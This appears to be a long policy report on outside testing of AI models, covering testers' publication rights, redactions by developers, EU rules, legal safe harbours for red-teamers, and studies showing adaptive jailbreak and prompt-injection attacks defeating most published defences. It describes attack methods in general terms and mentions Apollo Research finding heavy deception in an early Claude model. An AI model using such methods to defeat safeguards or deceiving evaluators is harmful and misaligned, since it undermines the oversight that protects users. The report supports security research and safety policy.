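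The developer also chooses what kind of work outsiders do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of third-party assessment: outside teams run evaluations using their own methods, outsiders review OpenAI's methods and evidence, and specialists try realistic tasks and record their judgements in surveys. OpenAI treats red-teaming, which it describes as stress-testing specific safeguards, as separate. A reader who sees "third-party assessment" in a system card therefore can't assume that anyone outside the company attacked the safeguards.

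OpenAI chose to have outside assessors review its methods for testing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Its staff fine-tuned the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and the assessors then spent several weeks examining the procedure and results. OpenAI changed the procedure in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. It argued that few outside organisations had the equipment to repeat such large experiments. That is a fair reason, but people who only read about an experiment will find it hard to discover that a different attack would have worked better.

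Google described a looser arrangement in its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5. Outside groups worked within particular subject areas but developed their own methods. The report summarised their work without naming the groups.

Developers sometimes have good safety reasons to restrict testers' methods. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, a security firm that tests its models, had run hacking exercises that were meant to be offline, but a mistake in the set-up gave the models internet access. After such an incident, a developer can reasonably insist on approving the test environment. But the restriction should appear in the report, because a team that couldn't connect the model to outside software has no evidence about what an attacker could do by connecting it.

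An attack's reported success rate depends on what counts as success. Suppose testers send 200 requests for help with a chemical weapon, and the model gives complete instructions 4 times and useful partial instructions another 36 times. The attack succeeds 2% of the time if only complete instructions count, and 20% if partial help counts too. Partial help can be enough for someone who already knows the other steps, so a report that gives only the lower figure would mislead readers. The safest course is for the developer and the testers to agree on the definition before testing starts, and for the testers to publish it with the result.

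### What the contract lets testers publish

OpenAI's 2025 statement includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, which few developers have made public. The first excerpt allows testers to use their work for non-commercial research and publication if they reveal no confidential information and OpenAI approves the text in writing beforehand.

That excerpt defines confidential information very broadly, covering the outputs of any model that the public can't use by the proposed publication date, including unreleased "versions and snapshots". A tester who waits for the launch may still be unable to publish. If a firm tests a checkpoint in August and OpenAI releases a later version in September, the firm's findings remain confidential because the August checkpoint is still unreleased. The same applies to helpful-only versions, which the public never gets and from which testers can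 learn the most about what the safeguards hide.

A second excerpt also makes the terms of the contract confidential, so a tester bound by it would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers that OpenAI had the right to block the report. A third, more generous excerpt ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish non-commercial work on the publicly available version without approval.

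OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. Both purposes are legitimate, and a developer can catch testers' mistakes. But the published clause doesn't limit OpenAI to those grounds or set a deadline for a reply. Delaying a critical report by six months could have much the same effect as rejecting it, because customers might have moved to a newer model by then.

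METR's report on GPT-5 shows that testers may have to give up some control over publication to get better information. METR disclosed in the report that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the text because METR had received sensitive information. METR said this was true of no other report on its website at the time. The answers to METR's checklist made its conclusions sounder, but they came with a right of approval that could have kept those conclusions from the public. By disclosing this condition, METR at least let readers take it into account when judging the report.

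### From the findings to the system card

After testing, the developer writes its own account of what the testers found. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". Another answer in the survey confirmed that outside organisations had been involved but withheld their names, so readers could not look for the testers' own accounts.

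Developers sometimes publish findings that embarrass them. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that Apollo Research had found so much deception in an early version that it advised against releasing it. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem before launch. The card is good evidence that a developer can report a harsh assessment candidly, but it doesn't show what other system cards left out.

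Readers can check a summary properly only if the tester publishes separately. The clearest recent case concerns the speed of Anthropic's own research. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

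Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out the uncertainty. The company uses two as a threshold, and a reader of the August report would have thought Anthropic was safely below it, while a reader of the private version would have thought Anthropic might already have reached it.

METR had found a more basic error in an earlier report, Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026. Anthropic argued there that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey of staff who used them. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too coarse to be informative about the overall risk even without that error. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have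 disagreed on the report's evidence alone.

Anthropic planned to revise the report in response, so METR published two reviews, one of the original text and one of the expected revision, and advised readers to rely on the first. Publishing both is useful because if a tester publishes only the final review, a developer can correct its report beforehand and leave the public thinking that the tester had few complaints.

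### What the EU Code sends to officials and the public

Under the EU's Code of Practice, the AI Office should learn much more about an outside test than the public does. Signatories send the Office a Model Report, which must include any available reports from independent external evaluators. Signatories must also explain why they chose those evaluators and what access and resources the evaluators had.

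For each relevant evaluation, signatories also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks. Random selection makes it harder for a developer to show officials only the reassuring exchanges, but five samples can easily miss a rare failure. If a jailbreak works once in every 100 attempts, five samples have about a 5% chance of including a success, so officials who suspect a problem will need to ask for more.

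The duty to pass on outside reports applies only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and evaluators are to keep control over the publication of their own findings. These limits protect a tester who doesn't want a draft circulated. They could also protect a developer whose contract makes the full report confidential, although the developer could waive a clause that exists for its own benefit. The AI Office should be very sceptical of any developer that cites such a clause to justify withholding a report.

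The Code requires developers to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary should describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. Developers may remove material that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they needn't publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to an older one. They also don't have to publish the evaluators' reports, so a developer could send officials a long, highly critical report and publish only a short, accurate summary that gives little sense of the criticism.

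### Anthropic's promise of external review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, offers the public more than the Code does. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In some circumstances it also promises to give an outside reviewer a private version and ask for public comments.

A review is compulsory only if two conditions are met. First, the report must cover a "highly capable" model, one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Second, the redactions must be so important that someone with only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agreed with the company. Anthropic's chief executive, its board, the officer responsible for the policy or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that oversees the company's public mission)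 can decide that a report meets the second condition. Since version 3.2, the Trust can also request a review when neither condition applies, and it must approve the reviewers, according to the policy's record of changes (Anthropic, 2026).

The first condition leaves too much to Anthropic. A model can cross the threshold by doubling the pace of AI progress, if automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. Whether a review is required can therefore depend on whether Anthropic itself judges the pace to have doubled or to be just below double. The second condition has some internal protection, because at least 200 employees see the unredacted report and could object if the redactions hid something important from the public.

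Reviewers receive the Risk Report with only the redactions that Anthropic needs to comply with the law or preserve its legal rights. They assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound. They also judge the redactions, including whether the stated reasons are convincing and whether the missing material is relevant to any disagreement. They may not reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but Anthropic promises not to restrict anything else they publish, including complaints about how it treated them.

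These are good terms for publication, but they guarantee less access than they might appear to. The reviewer is entitled to the report but not to the data behind it, and Anthropic says only that it expects to spend some time answering questions. The review also needn't delay anything, since the chief executive and the responsible officer approve the report before it goes to the board, and the reviewer gets it within a week of the board receiving it. Anthropic then asks for comments within 30 days. It hopes reviews will eventually be finished before the board considers the report.

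METR has completed several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, beginning with a pilot in October 2025. In that pilot, METR (2025) saw redacted and unredacted drafts, obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, and judged the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) also used an unredacted version to review the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

The two reviews from the autumn of 2026 appear to have been voluntary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Trust hadn't requested a review of the August report and thought it should request one next time. For the October review of the section on misalignment, Anthropic had the right to redact the text or veto publication, which is much stricter than what the policy promises reviewers. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic made no redactions and that its feedback changed none of their conclusions.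 Writers who know about a veto may soften a draft in advance even if nobody uses it, but the disclosure by Jurkovic and colleagues gives readers some reassurance.

By then, Anthropic had agreed to different terms for the six METR evaluators working in its offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that they could publish their conclusions without a company veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that Anthropic could still require redactions of some sensitive findings. The November assessment soon showed how much Anthropic could redact.

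### Dangerous details and commercial secrets

The case for withholding a working jailbreak is very strong, and it can still hold after the developer has fixed the problem, because a method that breaks one company's safeguards may work on another's. Readers can judge how safe the model is without seeing the wording, but they need to know that the jailbreak exists, how many kinds of request it works on and whether the developer has fixed it.

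Most of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment seems to have been of another kind. The company told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This could be a safety reason, because faster progress elsewhere would leave less time for precautions. But a company would also want to remove such information for commercial reasons, and outsiders who can't read the passages can't tell which reason mattered more.

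Liam Byrne, chair of a British House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the basis for the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, said Anthropic couldn't give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White described the information as highly commercially sensitive and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". White also said the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, including that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate.

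Anthropic's agreement is some support for the conclusion, because a company has little reason to accept an alarming conclusion that its own data contradict. But it doesn't replace the evidence. According to METR, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same material.

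Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a broader argument against relying on private verdicts. An auditor can check a company's accounts because accountants have largely settled how to keep them. Cotra argues that the study of how people might lose control of AI has no comparable methods, and that companies make no standard claims about it for an evaluator to verify. Experts can't develop those standards if they have to trust one another's judgement without seeing the evidence.

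The best argument for letting developers redact is that they would share less if evaluators could publish everything. METR might have had to choose between a heavily redacted assessment and one based only on the public report. The dispute over the factor of two shows that the redacted one is better. But that doesn't mean the developer should have the final say on every redaction. Someone bound to secrecy, such as an official or a second evaluator, could read the redacted passages and report whether each redaction was necessary. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers of its Risk Reports are supposed to do this, but nobody has publicly done it for METR's assessment.

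### Disclosing the limits of a test without disclosing an attack

A tester can reveal a lot about its working conditions without helping an attacker. METR now begins its reports with a short redaction statement. In the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The assessment included a table showing which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. In its earlier report on four developers, METR was able to state that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

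Six Apollo Research staff are to spend four months inside OpenAI, examining whether models try to subvert the methods meant to align or control them. OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research could publicly explain the conditions and limitations of the work, a kind of permission that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise sets out what Transluce staff will examine during a six-week stay, the conditions they will work under and what Transluce expects to publish.

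These rights have already been useful in a dispute about the programme. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for scoping the work, resolving disputes and publishing results. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers said the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots but agreed that they didn't meet the promise. Outsiders could compare the terms with the promise because the testers had described those terms before they had any results.

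A red team could apply the same approach to safeguards without telling attackers what to type. It might report that it tested the 3 September version for 12 working days with the filters on, and that the developer had excluded cyberattacks from the scope. It could say that it found two methods that defeated the safeguards on most requests in one prohibited area, that the developer had blocked one, and that it was withholding both. It could also disclose that the developer had removed two paragraphs from the draft, one of which affected a conclusion.

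METR found that it couldn't explain certain redactions clearly without revealing what they covered. News that a universal jailbreak remains unfixed might also encourage attackers to look for it, so the tester may need to delay reporting this for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, while the developer works on a repair. The two sides should agree on the length of the delay in their contract before testing begins, when neither knows how bad the findings will be.

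## Can researchers test a model without the developer's invitation?

Uninvited researchers sign no testing agreement, so the developer doesn't control their topics or publication through one, but they usually have only a customer's access and rights. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that AI companies can control outside research more tightly than earlier internet companies could. People can use a search engine without an account and read many social media posts without the platform's help, but a chatbot usually requires an account and shows its replies only to the person who asked.

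### Terms of service and suspended accounts

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All five prohibited platform abuse, and often defined it to include breaching a model's guardrails and getting around a ban. A red-teamer can therefore break the rules with the first successful jailbreak. The terms are also often vague and change at irregular intervals, so researchers have to guess whether a company would object to a particular study.

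Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research, though they withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. In the best-documented case, the artist Reid Southen, one of Longpre's co-authors, showed that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted material. Midjourney banned him twice and added a warning to its terms that users who tried to infringe intellectual property could face legal action or a permanent ban. Southen opened two more accounts and finished the project. Other researchers may find that harder, because companies can block a credit card or email address, and lost subscriptions can cost hundreds of dollars.

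A ban can also end a researcher's other work on the same model, so some people choose less sensitive subjects. Longpre and colleagues based this observation on informal discussions with people already doing safety research, which left out anyone the risk had deterred entirely. They also found that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. This evidence shows that the risk of a ban deters some research, but not how much.

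### Computer-misuse and copyright law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they were given. A developer could argue that a jailbreak does this, although Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the law on attacks against AI models is complicated. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and because it defines such research in terms of security flaws, it may not cover a researcher who gets a chatbot to produce racist abuse without compromising anyone's computer.

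In February 2024, while defending itself against the *New York Times*' copyright lawsuit, OpenAI accused the newspaper of having "hacked" ChatGPT when it used prompts to gather evidence. OpenAI was arguing against an opponent in court, not suing a red-teamer, but the accusation gave researchers a reason to take the legal risk seriously.

They also worried about section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works. Models may contain copyrighted software, so a developer might claim that its safeguards were such locks. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one covering research into bias, and the Hacking Policy Council and others asked the Office to extend it to other harmful outputs. NTIA, the federal agency that the Office must consult, supported making this research possible,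 but the Office refused the exemption on 25 October 2024 (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

The reasons, set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), were better for researchers than the refusal suggests. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, considered three barriers that researchers face:

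- Accounts: a researcher who opens a new account after a ban may breach the terms of service, but still logs in with valid credentials. Hacking the login system could violate section 1201.
- Rate limits: these cap the number of requests a user can send in a given period. A researcher who spaces out the requests is complying with the limit.
- Safeguards: the model appears to process a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other prompt, so the prompt doesn't disable a lock.

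The Register concluded that researchers were hindered by the companies' control of their platforms, including their power to enforce their terms, rather than by section 1201, and that an exemption would not have helped them. One team in the record had left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main jailbreaking study because repeated attempts got its accounts suspended, and a copyright exemption would not have restored the accounts.

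The Hacking Policy Council welcomed the clarification, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. The win is partial because the Register relied on a limited record and stressed that she was not approving the conduct. A court could still reach a different conclusion about another technique.

### Legal and technical safe harbours

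Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. One was a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its disclosure rules. It would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of service that prohibited the research. If someone else sued them, the company would make it known that they had acted in good faith.

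A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, offer a transparent way to appeal suspensions, and restore any account it suspended by mistake. It could not limit research merely because the results might hurt its interests. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy, avoid disrupting the service and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

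The proposal depends on who judges whether a researcher acted in good faith. A company that keeps "sole discretion" over the question can withdraw its promise from researchers whose findings embarrass it. Longpre and colleagues therefore wanted courts to be able to judge researchers' conduct afterwards, and suggested that universities or non-profits decide who gets protected accounts. Each institution would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse traced to those keys. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data.

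More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting safe harbours in March 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) later cited the letter in its case for protecting outside evaluators. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), Klyman, Longpre and colleagues urged lawmakers to require the protections if companies didn't adopt them. But a company can waive only its own legal claims, so it can't protect a researcher from prosecution. This limit matters most for tests of whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material, because creating or possessing the results can be a crime whatever the motive.

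### Could malicious users claim protection?

Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbour would not protect a criminal who was caught extracting instructions for a weapon and claimed to be a red-teamer, because protection depends on conduct rather than job title. Someone who broke the law, hid the flaw or used it to harm people would fail the conditions when a court reviewed the case, so malicious users would face the same legal deterrent as before.

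This answer is convincing for the legal safe harbour, because a lawsuit comes after the event anyway. It is weaker for the technical one, because a company suspends accounts partly to stop harm in progress. A red-teamer's early prompts about a nerve agent may look the same as those of someone planning to use it. If the company waits to see whether the user files a report, a malicious user may already have the recipe. Filing a report wouldn't prove good intentions either, since someone could report a jailbreak after copying everything it revealed.

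Longpre and colleagues accept that the main difficulty is telling the two groups apart, so they suggest reviewing researchers in advance or hearing appeals after a suspension. Advance review seems necessary for the most dangerous subjects, though it means the researcher needs permission. For a study of political bias, where a few more prompts can do little damage, an appeal should be enough.

### Reporting a flaw that affects several companies

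A researcher who finds a jailbreak must also work out whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Longpre and others for the point that systems for reporting AI flaws were neither streamlined nor compatible with one another. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a coordinated system like the one used for software vulnerabilities, with standard reports, rules for testers, safe harbours and centres that pass each report to the right organisations. A company could subscribe to reports tagged with its model's name, and a government agency to those tagged "cybersecurity".

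*FLARE-AI* compares 12 existing reporting systems. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and nine allowed public disclosure. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. If a jailbreak works on four companies' models, the researcher may have to fill in four different forms, because the recipients seldom pass reports to one another. Some researchers post their jailbreaks on social media instead.

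After consulting 49 experts, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built a form with six required fields that can send one report to several developers, incident databases and coordinating bodies. Researchers can also download the report and send it themselves, which is useful for a universal jailbreak because each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. The form also includes a warning about child sexual abuse material, since reporters could break the law by attaching it. Only one of the 12 existing systems had such a warning. Companies can still ignore a report or leave the flaw unfixed.

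### What the EU Code gives evaluators after release

The European Commission's Code of Practice contains the most detailed promise of protection. The promise covers independent external evaluators who apply to the developer for free access to a model after its release. This process is close to the advance review that Longpre and colleagues proposed, except that the developer does the reviewing.

Evaluators get the version with the fewest safeguards and the version on the market that is most capable for the risk in question. Developers can provide all this through an API, on their own premises or hardware, or by releasing the weights. They may give fewer people access to the less protected version and impose stricter security for it. None of this applies to a risk for which the model qualifies as similarly safe to an older one.

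Signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for their tests or for publishing the findings. That amounts to both kinds of safe harbour. To keep the protection, evaluators must not deliberately:

- disrupt the service without permission;
- misuse users' confidential data;
- use their access in ways that pose a significant risk to public safety;
- use their findings to threaten anyone.

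They must also follow the developer's published disclosure procedure, which can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings. That is about six weeks, roughly half the 90 days that Longpre and colleagues describe as usual. The delay can be longer if publication would materially increase a systemic risk, as it probably would for an unfixed jailbreak that helps people make biological weapons. Developers may not train their models on the evaluators' prompts or the replies without permission, so they can't simply teach a model to pass the test.

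These terms are much better than an ordinary customer's, but they appear to protect only the evaluators a developer has admitted. A student who tests the public chatbot without applying, or whose application the developer rejects, still depends on the company's general policies.

### What the main developers promise

Those policies give more protection to people who look for conventional security flaws than to people who jailbreak models. Klyman and colleagues reviewed seven developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. The table combines their February 2025 findings for OpenAI, Google, Meta and Cohere with later policies from Anthropic and OpenAI (2026). The companies may have since changed the older policies.

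| Developer | Legal protection | Treatment of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No legal action over good-faith research, as judged by Anthropic alone (May 2026) | Outside the main bug bounty, but researchers can report them by email |
| OpenAI | Covered "model issues research" and, in limited cases, academic safety research (February 2025) | Outside the public safety bounty, apart from private campaigns that researchers apply to join (March 2026) |
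| Google | Covered security research (February 2025) | Not covered by that protection |
| Meta | Covered security research, at Meta's sole discretion (February 2025) | Not covered by that protection |
| Cohere | No explicit legal promise (February 2025) | Allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks, with appropriate disclosure |

Anthropic invites the public to report universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats, through a form described in its *Public Vulnerability Reporting*. But its bug bounty policy covers research on the company's infrastructure and code, so it isn't clear that the policy's safe harbour protects someone who reports a jailbreak. In the policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action but doesn't mention account suspensions. It also asks researchers not to disclose a flaw until it confirms in writing that they may, and gives no deadline for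 that confirmation.

Companies that want to offer more can adopt the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a template that the bug bounty platform HackerOne (2026) launched in January 2026. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith researchers from any terms that would interfere with their work, and promises not to sue or report them for bypassing its safeguards. The definition of good faith includes tests for "unintended" outputs as well as security flaws. The statement doesn't expressly guarantee that accounts will stay open, though a company that had waived its terms would find a suspension hard to justify. It also covers only the company's own systems, so a researcher who tests a shopping assistant built on another firm's model may need permission from both companies.

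No researcher seems to have publicly relied on one of these safe harbours in 2025 or 2026, and no developer seems to have publicly refused to honour one. That could mean companies leave red-teamers alone, or that researchers avoid the work most likely to need this protection. Developers could settle the question by publishing how many research accounts they suspend each year and how many they restore on appeal.

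### Open-weight models and the limits of testing after release

A researcher who downloads an open-weight model can test it on a private computer, where the developer can't watch the prompts or suspend an account. Longpre and colleagues give this as one reason Meta's Llama models are popular with red-teamers. Local testing also allows the deeper access described earlier, and the downloaded copy stays the same, so another team can repeat an experiment years later. The developer keeps some legal control through the licence. Llama 2's, for example, ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

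Tests of a downloaded model can't show how well a company's hosted product resists attack, because the product may have input filters and account monitoring that the downloaded copy lacks. To learn what customers can make a closed model do, researchers still have to attack it through an account.

Testing after release has found serious weaknesses. Longpre and colleagues list attacks that used languages with little training data, and others that used the developer's own fine-tuning service to remove a model's safeguards. Thousands of people with different skills can spend months on a public model, while a hired team may have two weeks. But attackers get access to the model on the same day as researchers. A criminal who finds a universal jailbreak on launch day can use it for a month if researchers take three weeks to find it and the developer needs another ten days to block it.

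If a hosted model has a flaw, the developer can add a filter or withdraw the model. It can't recall weights that people have downloaded, and anyone who wants to keep the flaw can ignore a corrected version. Testing before release is therefore most important for open-weight models, even though they are the easiest to test afterwards. The Code mentions holding back the weights at first as one possible safeguard. A developer could offer a hosted version for three months, let uninvited researchers attack it, and release the weights only after fixing what they found.

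## What does testing against an adaptive attacker require?

An adaptive attacker learns how a defence works, designs an attack for it, and keeps trying when the first attempts fail. Computer security researchers normally assume this kind of attacker, and a red team has to work the same way, or its failure to break a model is only weak evidence that the model is secure. A tester who only runs last year's jailbreaks hasn't met this standard, even if the model refuses them all and nobody at the company influenced the result.

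### From ciphers to image classifiers

The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. After the enemy captures a copy of the system, an army can change its keys more easily than it can replace the whole system. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the principle to machine learning, allowing a defender to rely on a secret only if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. A filter's hidden list of banned phrases would fail the second condition, because anyone can type phrases and see which ones the filter blocks.

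Carlini and colleagues wrote about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, to make a program misclassify them. Researchers had proposed many defences, but others soon showed that most of the tests supporting them were wrong or incomplete. Random testing is little help against an opponent who looks for the worst case. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tries have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who understands the system may be able to find that input directly.

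Ready-made attacks can also fail against a system that is still vulnerable. Some defences scrambled the gradients that standard attack programs followed, so the programs failed even though the weakness remained. An attacker who knew this could recover the gradients from the system's answers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) demonstrated attacks on seven defences and concluded that a convincing test should at least tell the attacker the model's design and training method and allow them to query it.

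By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, but the tests still missed serious weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used well-known techniques to defeat all thirteen defences they chose from three leading conferences. The defences' developers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than the developers' failed ones, partly because Tramèr and colleagues identified and targeted the one or two parts of a complicated defence that mattered. A red-team report that calls its attacks "adaptive" should therefore explain what the testers changed for the particular model and why.

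### Twelve defences and a contest

Researchers working on language models then repeated the mistake. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) observed that researchers usually tested new defences against a fixed set of old attacks, or against a generic attack program with little computing power. The 14 authors, several of them employees of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, ran much harder tests on 12 well-known defences. Two of the tests concerned jailbreaks and the other ten concerned prompt injections, in which a third party hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user.

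| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions keep the model on the user's task or tell it to resist harmful requests | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, 95% or more; RPO, up to 98% |
| Training | The model learns from examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ, 100%; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
| Filters | A separate model screens what goes in or comes out | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, about 90% or more; PIGuard, 71% |
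| Hidden checks | The system runs a secret task to see whether an input has changed the model's behaviour | Data Sentinel, over 80%; MELON, 95% |

Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. The gap is clearest for MetaSecAlign, whose designers reported a 2% success rate for the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks. The adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting.

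In each automated attack, a program repeatedly proposed inputs, scored the results and revised the most promising attempts. In one version, a language model rewrote earlier attempts using comments and scores from a second model, with up to 800 queries per task. In another, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, rewarding it for success, and gave it the section of each paper that explained how the defence worked. They also used a gradient-based attack against one defence, though they consider such methods unreliable for text.

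The MELON defence runs the model a second time on a different, hidden task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions in both runs. Against one model, the search program succeeded 76% of the time without details of the defence and 95% of the time when the researchers supplied them.

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. Entrants could see the model's reasoning and actions after each attempt, but they weren't told which defences, if any, were running. Together they beat every challenge. The search program attempted 29 of the challenges and beat 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each challenge and the program made only one run. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them beat 75%, and the program did better than the other two.

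The search program's success also depended on the model behind the defence. With GPT-5 Mini, its success rate ranged from 47% to 81% across defences. The benchmark's standard fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a tester who ran only that attack would have given the model a perfect score. The search program beat the same undefended model 75% of the time.

The study is weaker evidence of how much effort an attack takes, because the researchers wanted to know whether attackers could beat each defence at all. In the contest, about one in 9 submissions (11.1%) beat one Gemini model without MELON, compared with about one in 250 (0.4%) with it. If a company suspended accounts after 30 suspicious attempts, that difference would stop many attackers, but it would only delay a patient one with plenty of accounts.

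Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL, in which a model plans its actions before it reads anything untrusted, because their attacks were bound to fail on most of the chosen tasks. They point out that such designs suit fewer tasks. Five of the researchers had also co-written the CaMeL paper, so it would be good for someone else to test how strong the defence is.

### Later tests and stronger defences

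Later studies have mostly confirmed the gap, though some found a smaller one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences for a small open model. The best attack's success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on average, and on a second small model the gap was 11.5 percentage points. For jailbreaks, *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler broke both released Circuit Breakers models every time after changing the original evaluation's attack in three ways.

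Defences outside the model have done better in some tests. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to make models reveal secrets. The attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such code can protect a password by looking for an exact string, but it would probably be much less effective at blocking advice on making a nerve agent, which a model can word in countless ways.

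CaMeL also enforces its rules outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing it and similar designs against an attacker who knows the rules, and says the outcome under a strong, optimised attack is unknown. Filters that are trained models can be harder to break than the four that Nasr and colleagues broke. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), red-teamers found only one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours of working on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

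People may no longer be the strongest attackers. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind report that by autumn 2026, prompt injections reused from a public contest worked on recent Gemini models less than 1% of the time. The researchers then assigned 16 AI agents to each of 100 tasks. The agents worked in teams, shared notes, and had up to 320 tries to make a model take one action unrelated to its user's request.

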